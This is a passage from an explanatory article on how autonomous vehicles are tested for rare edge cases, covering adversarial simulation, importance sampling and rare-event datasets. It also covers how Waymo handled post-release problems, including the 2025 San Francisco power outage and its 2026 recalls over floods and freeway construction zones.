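Regulators can also stop publishing the exact test. Patrick Seiniger of BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, told the same workshop that conventional vehicle regulations use a few precisely defined worst cases on a clean test track. He described a newer approach, first used for heavy-vehicle emissions, that sets broad requirements and chooses the test cases partly at random. One of his slides shows that the same pedestrian dummy is harder to detect when it comes out of long grass that hides part of its legs than when it crosses bare asphalt.

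If tests are loosely specified, the technical service, the organisation that carries them out for the approval authority, could pick easy cases. Seiniger's answer is market surveillance, in which an authority tests vehicles already on sale and can choose harder cases. Manufacturers then have to build systems that work across the whole range of conditions, because they cannot tune them to a known list of tests. But the authority can vary only the conditions its own engineers have thought of.

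## How testers search for cases nobody has listed

Regulators who vary their tests and developers who look for faults before release both have to turn a general idea of danger into tests that can be run on a computer or a test track, and then choose a few from a practically unlimited supply. To find cases, they can look through recordings of real traffic, or create new traffic in a simulator and steer it towards a crash.

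### From a sentence to a test

Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the events in words, a logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value. For example, a slower car on a motorway moves into the lane ahead of an automated car and then brakes:

| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
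|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–110 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Gap when the other car moves in | 5–60 m | 30 m |
| Braking by the other car | 0.1–4.6 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |

The braking range is an example from Rahmani and colleagues, and the other numbers are assumptions. A simulator can run the concrete scenario directly. If the automated car takes half a second to react, it has to brake at about 5.4 m/s² to avoid a collision. Tyres on dry concrete allow about 7.4 m/s², so a good system should pass.

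Developers can take the ranges from recorded traffic. Rahmani and colleagues describe one method that fits a statistical curve to each quantity and keeps the range that contains 99% of the values. It assumes the quantities are independent, which they often aren't. A driver may squeeze into a 10-metre gap when both cars are going the same speed, but will rarely do so when travelling 40 km/h slower. Other methods avoid this assumption but need more data.

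An expert can also extend a range beyond anything in the recordings. If the other car brakes at 6 m/s², the automated car needs about 6.7 m/s², which is close to the limit. On snow, neither car can brake harder than about 2 m/s², and the automated car would hit the other car. But the table does not include road surface, so a tester could try every combination of its values without finding this collision.

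### Searching the recordings

Fleets record far more driving than anyone can watch, so developers use software to find the parts worth watching. In the simplest method, software tags each stretch of a recording with activities such as "lane change" or "braking", and testers search for combinations of tags. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, use such a search to count how often a type of scenario occurs, then simulate the automated car's response and estimate the injuries. If cut-ins happened five times an hour and one in ten million injured somebody, they would cause one injury in two million hours of driving. However, a tag search finds only the types of scenario that somebody has named.

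Testers can instead search using a measure of danger, such as time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the scenario above, the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second as the other car moves in, so the time-to-collision is 6 seconds. Rahmani and colleagues report that a threshold of 2 seconds worked best for finding near misses between vehicles and pedestrians. A search that applied this threshold only at the moment of the cut-in would miss this case, although the car will soon have to brake hard. Another measure, the "brake threat number", is the braking a car needs divided by the most it can achieve. Once the other car brakes, this number is about 0.74, high enough to identify the situation as serious.

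Another approach is to look for recordings that are unlike the rest. Rahmani and colleagues describe a motorway study that did this for about 100,000 short driving scenarios filmed from drones:

1. A neural network compressed the lane layout and the movements of the vehicles at each moment into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network combined these lists into one list for the whole scenario.
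3. The software measured how far each scenario lay from its k-th nearest neighbour, the same distance score that researchers use to find unfamiliar images.

The researchers then showed 21 experts a mixture of outliers and randomly chosen scenarios. The experts tended to rate the outliers as more unusual, which suggests the method works better than picking at random. But they considered some of the highest-scoring scenarios normal, and others turned out to be errors in the data. The recordings contained no accidents, so the researchers could not test whether the method finds scenarios that lead to them.

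The method also uses only positions and movements. A child in a yellow raincoat waiting at the kerb has the same trajectory as a child in a grey coat, so comparing trajectories cannot tell them apart. Rahmani and colleagues describe newer systems that turn a scene into text and ask a language model whether anything is odd, such as a truck carrying traffic lights that are switched off. These systems can find strange combinations of ordinary objects, as long as the text describes the objects correctly.

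### Simulating the worst that traffic can do

Recordings contain only what has already happened. In an adversarial search, testers put the automated car in a simulator and use a second program to control the surroundings and try to make the car fail.

The second program could drive a truck into the car, which would reveal nothing about the car. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, discourages this by penalising unlikely events. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk while the search program controls the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's measurements. The score for each sequence of events is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, minus a large penalty if the sequence ends without a collision. The program tries many sequences and learns which ones score well.

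Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours the most likely route to a crash. For example, it ranks a crash that requires one movement with a probability of 1 in 1,000 above a crash that requires ten movements with a probability of 1 in 10 each, because the ten together have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The search produces a concrete scenario that an engineer can replay and study. The scenario doesn't show how often the car would crash in normal traffic, and a search that keeps finding variations of one failure can miss a completely different one.

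Motorway traffic is harder to search because many vehicles act at once. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a program control the eight vehicles nearest to the automated car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 accelerations, which gives 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations at every step. The program received 20 points for a crash and none otherwise.

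Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from such rewards, made no progress. Crashes were so rare that the program almost never earned a reward, an example of the problem that *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes. Feng and colleagues solved this by estimating at each step whether a crash was possible soon. They deleted the steps where it was not and joined the rest, so that the reward for a crash reached only the decisions that could have contributed to it. This removed 99.3% of the steps, and the program then learned to cause crashes.

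In one crash, a vehicle cut in front of the automated car and made it brake. Nothing critical happened for the next 2.8 seconds, until another vehicle changed lanes and caused the collision. Deleting the 28 steps between these two moves linked them directly. In another crash, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides. Real drivers seldom cooperate to trap somebody, though a developer may still learn something from the case. Testers have to either judge whether each crash is plausible or account for how unlikely it is.

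### Testing rare events often and counting them less

Importance sampling is a way to account for it. Testers make dangerous events much more common than they are in traffic, and then give each resulting crash a smaller weight. Let x be everything the surrounding traffic does in one test, P(x) its probability in normal traffic, and q(x) the probability with which the testers choose it. If A is a crash and n is the number of tests, the crash rate in normal traffic is

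P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i P(A | x_i) · P(x_i)/q(x_i)

P(A | x_i) is the chance of a crash in test i. If each test either ends in a crash or doesn't, P(A | x_i) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight is P(x_i)/q(x_i).

Suppose that a cut-in happens on 1 trip in 100,000, and that the car crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per million trips. In normal simulated traffic, testers would need about 50 million trips to see 50 crashes. If they make the cut-in happen in half of all tests, they can expect 50 crashes in only 1,000 tests. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. Adding up the 50 weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one per million.

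Zhao and colleagues used importance sampling to test lane changes. According to *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), their evaluation was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating normal traffic. Longer drives with more vehicles are much harder to test this way, because every extra decision can make the sampling weights more uneven. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that a few hostile moves in otherwise normal traffic are enough to greatly reduce the test distance. In the 2023 version, a neural network learns when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make such a move, while all the others drive normally.

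Feng and colleagues report how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | In normal traffic | With the learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
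| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software drove among simulated vehicles. The 25 million and 21 million tests there are estimates, since nobody could drive that many. For the 400-metre highway, however, the group ran about 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 per 10 million tests, compared with 3.21 per thousand in the learned traffic, and the two rates agreed once the crashes were weighted.

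Crashes were therefore about 20,000 times more frequent in the learned traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100 times. The speed-up was smaller because the weights are uneven, so a few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate. Even so, the check against normal simulated traffic is strong evidence that the method measures what it is meant to measure.

The formula is accurate only if q(x) is greater than zero for every situation that can occur and can cause a crash. Suppose the car in the earlier example also fails to detect a child in a yellow raincoat, which causes one more crash per million trips. If the testers never include the child, they will still calculate a rate of one per million when the true rate is two, and running more tests will make the wrong answer look more certain.

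The weights also depend on P(x), which the testers have to estimate. If sudden cut-ins are twice as common as they think, the true crash rate in the example is twice their estimate. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, describe matching the statistics of real traffic as a long-standing problem and train a neural network on recorded trajectories to do it better. Feng and colleagues call their results "unbiased" because the results agree on average with simulated normal traffic, but whether they also agree with real traffic depends on the simulation.

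### Thousands of rare clips

Driving companies have also started to publish collections of real rare events for others to train and test on. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's collection for end-to-end systems, which contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long with images from eight cameras. The clips include a flock of birds in the road and a falling scooter.

Software searched Waymo's driving logs with rules for categories such as construction, cyclists, animals and debris. An AI model was also used to find unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed these miles and kept about 30% of them, roughly 0.03% of the total miles.

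The review shows how many of the selected clips were rare, but not how many rare events the search missed. If 1 mile in 10,000 of the unselected driving contained one, that would add about 640 miles to the roughly 2,100 that people kept. The search rules also use labels from Waymo's own software, including the objects it detects and tracks. If that software failed to detect the child in the raincoat, a rule for pedestrians would not select the clip. The search can therefore easily miss the failures that developers most need to find. Reviewing a random sample of the unselected driving would give some idea of how many it missed.

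Xu and colleagues score a model by comparing its planned path with three paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. The raters start at 10 and usually subtract 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path gets the same rating as a rated path if it stays close to it. At speeds above about 40 km/h, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after 3 seconds. Beyond those limits the score falls quickly, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores about 6.3 at 3 seconds. The final score averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds and is never below 4.

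Poutine, the best of the models with published details in 2025, averaged 7.986, while Swin-Trajectory, a much simpler model, averaged 7.543. These averages don't show how often a model fails. A model that scored 10 on two thirds of the clips and the minimum of 4 on the rest would average 8, and so would one that made a single safety error in every clip. In a separate experiment, training on the collection raised a basic model's score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

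The test also ends once the model has planned a path. The model never drives that path, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next, and other road users can't react to it. On the road, a model that drifts slightly off course in the first second may end up in a position that the recording doesn't contain.

The robotaxi company Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, have released a larger collection. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes 20,000 clips with camera images, lidar and detailed maps. The clips come with written explanations, checked by people, of where things are, what the car should do, and what would happen if it acted differently. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, reports that people and AI models together chose 105 hours of clips from 10,000 hours of driving. Motional planned to open a public competition in September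 2026 and select the winners in December.

Motional kept about 1% of its recordings and Waymo about 0.03%. Rare events are unlikely to be thirty times more common on Motional's streets, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two companies decide what is rare. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often a car will meet an edge case. The written explanations may help developers see why a model made a bad decision, but a model can also learn to produce a good explanation for a bad path, so testers have to check both the explanation and the path.

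### Elephants on request

A developer can also generate a rare scene that no car has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that does this. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that can generate interactive scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

In the simulator, engineers can change the car's movements to see what would have happened if it had driven differently, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have recorded.

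Generating scenes from written descriptions removes one limit of the other methods. An engineer who thinks of a yellow raincoat can request a scene with a child wearing one on a wet evening, and can change the coat's colour to check whether it caused a failure, without waiting for a car to fail to detect a real child. Somebody still has to think of the raincoat, however. An automatic search could vary the description instead, but it would need some way to tell strange but possible scenes from impossible ones.

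A realistic scene also helps only if the test specifies what the car should do in it, such as whether it should stop when it reaches floodwater. In the same year that Waymo showed its flooded cul-de-sac, it issued a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop at a flooded road. The company may or may not have used such scenes to test that behaviour.

### When the simulator and the road disagree

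A simulated scene can differ from reality in ways that people don't notice but that affect a neural network. Simulated rain may look convincing but lack the small distortions that real drops cause on a lens. Rahmani and colleagues list other problems, including lidar that becomes less accurate with distance, false radar echoes, and people who behave irrationally. The car may fail a test only because of something artificial in the scene, which wastes an engineer's time. It may also detect a simulated child easily but miss a real one, which is far more dangerous because nobody will investigate a test the car passed.

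Kriston and colleagues raise the related concern that a vehicle may pass an edge case in an artificial test because something about the test conditions changed, rather than because it recognised the danger. They suggest examining how the vehicle reached its decision as well as what it did.

Developers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by recreating a real recording in the simulator and running the same perception software on both versions. If the software detects 95 of 100 real pedestrians and 99 of their simulated copies, the simulation is too easy. Developers should also check whether the one pedestrian the software missed in simulation was among the five it missed in the recording. Rahmani and colleagues recommend feeding real sensor data into simulated scenarios, which avoids some of the artificial effects of simulation.

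These comparisons need a real recording, and the rarest scenes don't have one. Waymo's cars have probably recorded very little lidar data from elephants, so there is almost nothing to compare the simulated elephant with. The announcement describes the simulator as highly realistic but gives no measurements of how closely the simulator's output matches real sensor data. A developer could at least put the raincoat on a dummy, wet the test track and compare the results. That would be slow and expensive for thousands of scenes, but affordable for the few that the simulator marks as dangerous.

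Different parts of the system also need different kinds of realism. Feng and colleagues varied only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, which is suitable for testing whether the car leaves enough space or brakes in time. They left rain, glare and clothing for later work. If a developer achieved a very low simulated crash rate but nobody had tested the perception software in the rain, the simulation would show only that the car can drive well when it knows what is around it.

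### What a coverage figure counts

Testers often report coverage, which is the share of a set of situations that they have tested. If the four quantities in the cut-in example each have 10 possible values, there are 10,000 concrete scenarios. A simulator can run them all, and the tester can report 100% coverage. Coverage helps testers find untested situations in the set and check that a software update has gone through the same tests as the last version. But the car might still fail at a speed between two of the chosen values, and the scenarios still don't vary the road surface.

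When there are too many cases to test them all, a tester can choose a small, representative sample. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 118 cases from 55,920 stretches of normal driving and 90 crashes in an American study of human drivers. Their method is designed to spread the cases widely, so that rare ones are included, and then weights each case so that together they match normal driving. It balanced these aims better than five other methods.

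The study measures how widely its cases are spread using the 48 numbers that describe each one. Of these, 28 concern the car's own speed and acceleration, and the other 20 concern the position and speed of the nearest vehicle. None describes the weather or what anything looks like. From about 300,000 stretches of normal driving, the group removed more than 80%, including those that were too slow, had no vehicle within 60 metres or lacked radar data. They also left out single-vehicle crashes. These choices suit a study of how cars interact, but a car could pass all 118 tests without having to detect a pedestrian.

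Rahmani and colleagues note that there is no "ground truth" against which to measure coverage of edge cases, because nobody has the complete list. Testers can extend their own list with ideas from experts, crash reports or a shared library such as D-RISK's, then explore each addition with automatic searches. Extending the list usually lowers the coverage figure. Adding four road surfaces to the cut-in example raises the number of scenarios to 40,000, so the same 10,000 tests now cover 25% instead of 100%. The car is no less safe, and its developer now knows to test it on snow.

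## What happens after release: remote help and repeated repairs

A robotaxi in service will eventually meet a situation that its developer never tested, with nobody at the wheel to take over. To limit the harm, the company can have a person help remotely while the car is still in the situation, and its engineers can later change the software or restrict where the car drives. Waymo needed both between December 2025 and November 2026, first in a power cut and then in a series of recalls.

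### Slowing, stopping and calling for help

When the software finds no course it rates as safe enough, it typically slows the car, which gives the sensors more time to resolve the scene. If that doesn't help, the car stops or pulls over and sends a request to a remote assistant. Koopman described this to Fortune (2025) as the usual design for automated vehicles. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stopped position that leaves little danger.

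A remote assistant usually answers the software's questions rather than steering the vehicle. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes Waymo's "fleet response" agents, who respond when the software is unsure about a situation. They receive live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. One good reason for this is video delay. At 40 mph a car travels about 9 metres in half a second, so a person steering with that much lag would always be reacting to an old picture.

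Stopping works well on a quiet street with a free kerb. But stopping in a freeway lane can cause a rear-end crash, and stopping in an intersection blocks other traffic. Pulling over can be even worse. In San Francisco in 2023, another driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. This fallback injured her further because the software had not detected that a person was under the car. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its service.

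### What a remote assistant needs

Koopman describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and doubts that they could operate generally without remote assistants. In his 2026 essay he sets four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
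4. The assistant has to be right, because the car often has no means of correcting a wrong answer.

Recognising the need for help is the hardest of these for the software. A network that labels a child in a yellow raincoat "traffic sign" with a softmax value of 0.99 gives the car no reason to request help. Remote assistance is therefore best suited to cases where the software's scores show uncertainty, and it can miss confident errors entirely. Lowering the threshold for a request would catch some of these errors but would also produce many more requests about ordinary scenes.

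The assistant joins in the middle of events and may have missed a crucial fact. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, and a pedestrian on the ground who may have tripped or may have been hit. Recorded views help with both, but watching them takes time, and he estimates that an assistant could need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, so on a freeway the answer may arrive long after the car has entered the closed lane. Company policy can also forbid assistants to move a car remotely, so they may understand the problem and still be unable to solve it.

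Remote assistants also make mistakes. If one reports a red light as green, the car may accelerate into the intersection, and Koopman thinks it is unreasonable to expect the software to notice the error in time. He wants companies to train, qualify and monitor assistants as safety-critical workers, and he rejects comparing them to a friend who gives optional advice over the phone.

Even if each condition held in 99% of edge cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 96%. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a scene that confuses the software may well confuse a person looking through the same cameras.

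Koopman goes further and argues that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. The four are a useful checklist, but they are too simple to explain the incidents, because any bad decision by the software can count as a failure to ask for help, even one that a better planner would not have made.

### A power cut and 70 assistants

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.

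Waymo's cars mostly handled the dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and with so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Waymo disclosed at a city hearing that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). There were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections.

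A rough calculation shows how 70 assistants can be plenty on one day and far too few on another. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time. If each car sends one request an hour on a normal day and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fleet sends about 42 requests a minute, enough to keep about 21 assistants busy.

Now suppose that the 800 cars around San Francisco each send a request after every three minutes of driving. The other 1,700 cars still occupy about 14 assistants, so the remaining 56 can give San Francisco 112 answers a minute. Each car then gets one answer about every 7 minutes, which means it drives for 3 minutes and stands still for about 4. If the growing jam makes scenes harder to understand and each answer takes a full minute, the wait rises to about 11 minutes. These request rates are assumptions, but whenever requests exceed what the staff can answer, stationary cars accumulate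 and add to the congestion that slows later answers.

The cars met Koopman's condition of recognising that they needed help, and arguably asked for it too often. The assistants ran out of time, and neither Waymo's explanation nor the reporting on the hearing mentions any who misread a scene or gave a wrong answer. Koopman told Fortune that the incident did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". That is mostly fair, although the rule for when to request confirmation is a design choice. Waymo had adopted its confirmation process during early deployment, according to Cyprus Mail, and a cautious rule that causes little trouble with a few cars can stop a fleet of hundreds.

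A second cause, according to the CBS report, was that cars lost contact with the company when the 5G mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. More assistants would shorten a queue, but they can't help a car that has lost its connection, so a car also needs a way to clear the intersection by itself.

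The stopped cars had consequences that no collision report would include. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reproduces text messages in which the mayor, Daniel Lurie, told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the locations Lurie had named were clear. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

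Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. According to a post by the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School, assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. An assistant could give a correct answer about one car, but that car would remain stuck if the one in front of it also needs help.

Waymo then began an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. This will presumably let them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations, which would shorten the queue but also remove a human check. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California has since allowed local officials to use geofencing, a digital boundary on the map, to limit access to an area during an emergency, according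 to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

Waiting caused trouble again seven months later. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in Fourth of July gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A better rule for dark signals would not have helped these cars. More broadly, Koopman advises planning for surges before they happen, including those that would follow a hurricane or an earthquake.

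### A flooded road in San Antonio

A car can also detect a hazard and drive on without waiting for advice. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA 26E026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo warned in the filing that a car entering such water can lose control.

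Waymo does not explain in the filing why the software kept the car moving. Deciding whether to stop is hard because cameras and lidar can detect the surface of the water but often not its depth. A car that stopped suddenly for every large puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind. Slowing down without stopping is reasonable in a shallow puddle but dangerous in a flood. Training on more images of water would not fix this unless the software also learned when to stop.

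Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive the same day, using weather controls and map changes to avoid times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the filing of 6 May covered 3,791 vehicles. All of them already had the restriction, but the final repair was still in development. In its acknowledgement of the filing, NHTSA told Waymo to describe that repair in an amended report.

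A weather-based restriction works only as well as the forecast it relies on. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restriction had apparently not kept the cars away from all the water.

### Ramp signs, then cones

Around the same time, Waymo cars began driving into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's chronology, which lists 13 entries on only three days:

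- On 11 April one car in Phoenix passed signs that closed a ramp and entered a construction zone.
- On 19 April five cars did the same in Phoenix.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a neighbouring lane and entered the work area.

After its cars entered construction closures in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. The Phoenix construction was planned in advance, and a company can often obtain the schedule for such work and mark the closure on its map. Waymo's cars later entered closures in the Bay Area by passing through a line of cones.

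Waymo said these happened either because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For example, a car avoiding a slow truck might move into the empty lane behind the cones. The planner could make this mistake even if the perception system detected every cone.

Five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven on another, because they ran the same software and met the same closures. The 13 entries are therefore closer to three independent failures than to 13, and three is the better count for estimating how often new kinds of failure occur.

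One passenger's account from May gives an idea of what "at speed" means in the filing. Elliot Slade told CBS News that the robotaxi carrying him and his fiancée sped up in a construction zone with lights and police ahead, and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo halted freeway driving again on 19 May and reported the recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June, according to NHTSA. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. The repair covered perception, planning and what happens if both fail. Cars began returning to the freeways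 on 25 June.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The cars then entered closed freeway lanes again. Citing the filing for recall 26E086, Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Another failure in the same week happened during a "traffic break" by the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which holds traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash further on. A Waymo car tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder, before the police blocked it.

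Only the movement of the police car closed the lanes, while every lane line and sign on that road would have indicated that they were open. According to Waymo's filing, the June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a freeway with no construction nearby, so a repair with that condition would not apply. A person would see ramp signs, cones and a weaving patrol car all as ways of closing a road, but software trained or programmed on two of them may not handle the third.

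California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions following the entries of 18 May. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before the DMV will consider lifting the ban.

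The June repair may have prevented many entries of the kind it was designed for. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October, but its fleet had grown in between. It also expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate of entries fell, because that would require the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures that the cars passed correctly.

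Koopman speculates that repairs may also fail to last because end-to-end networks make it hard to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior. Waymo's filing on the construction zones neither supports nor contradicts this. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's earlier software fix for stopped school buses failed as well.

### Restricting the car or repairing it

In all three recalls Waymo restricted the cars' operation before it had a repair.

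| Recall | Vehicles | Restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, flooded roads | 3,791 | From 20 April, at times and places with a raised flood risk on faster roads | Still in development when Waymo filed on 6 May |
| 26E035, freeway construction | 3,871 | From 19 May, on freeways | Installed 16–29 June |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | From November, on all US freeways | Still in development on 30 November |

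A company that owns all its cars can narrow their operational design domain within a day, as Waymo did after the flood, without having to know what caused the failure. The restriction is also easy to check, at least for freeways, because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its perception. Proving that a new version of the software recognises every form of closure would require a complete list of those forms, which nobody has.

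However, the restriction does not fix the software. Waymo's cars still use software that the company considers defective on freeways when they drive on surface streets, which also have cones, closed lanes and police officers. It is reasonable to treat the two kinds of road differently, because lower speeds make mistakes less dangerous and give the car and a remote assistant more time to respond. But when Waymo lifts the restriction, the cars will fail as before unless engineers have fixed the cause.

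The company must also be able to locate the boundary of a restriction. It can exclude freeways because their locations are mapped and fixed. But a street that has never flooded before may flood within minutes, and a crew may close a lane after a crash. A restriction can reliably exclude such floods and closures only by excluding far more, such as every road in a city whenever heavy rain is possible.

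Engadget notes that the freeway restriction could change the routes, length and cost of rides. Longer trips through city streets also mean more intersections, cyclists and pedestrians, so a ban that protects freeway workers can move some risk to other people. How much risk moves depends on how many passengers take the slower ride and how many find another way to travel.

### Few crashes and a repeated mistake

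In its defence, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, and a spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable streets and 82% fewer with any injury. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found a consistent trend in federal data, with Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling.

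A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark. The researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate part of the human crash rate because drivers don't report every crash to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found far fewer injury crashes in its own comparison, so neither point is a reason to dismiss the result.

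More importantly, the comparison only covers miles driven through January 2025. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, so the comparison contains no evidence about that service or about the software that drove into the closed lanes. It also compares only crashes, so it leaves out cars that enter a closed lane and hit nobody.

This failure could have only a small effect on the average. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries between 11 April and 9 November. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 120 million miles in that time, or 5 million miles per listed entry. If one entry in ten had injured somebody, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have risen from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, still 82% lower than the human drivers' rate of 3.77. If every entry had injured somebody, Waymo's rate would still have been 77% lower.

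That average is of little use to a road worker standing behind a row of cones, who needs to know how often a passing Waymo car drives through them compared with how often a human driver does. Waymo's rate could be higher or lower than the human one. No one can calculate it from the company's construction-zone filing, which counts the failures but not the closures that its cars handled correctly.

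The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. If the chance of a collision in each entry is p, the chance of 11 entries without one is (1 − p)¹¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.24. At 95% confidence, the autumn record therefore rules out only a chance of collision above about one in four per entry. This calculation assumes that the entries are independent, which may not be true of the three that happened on the same day.

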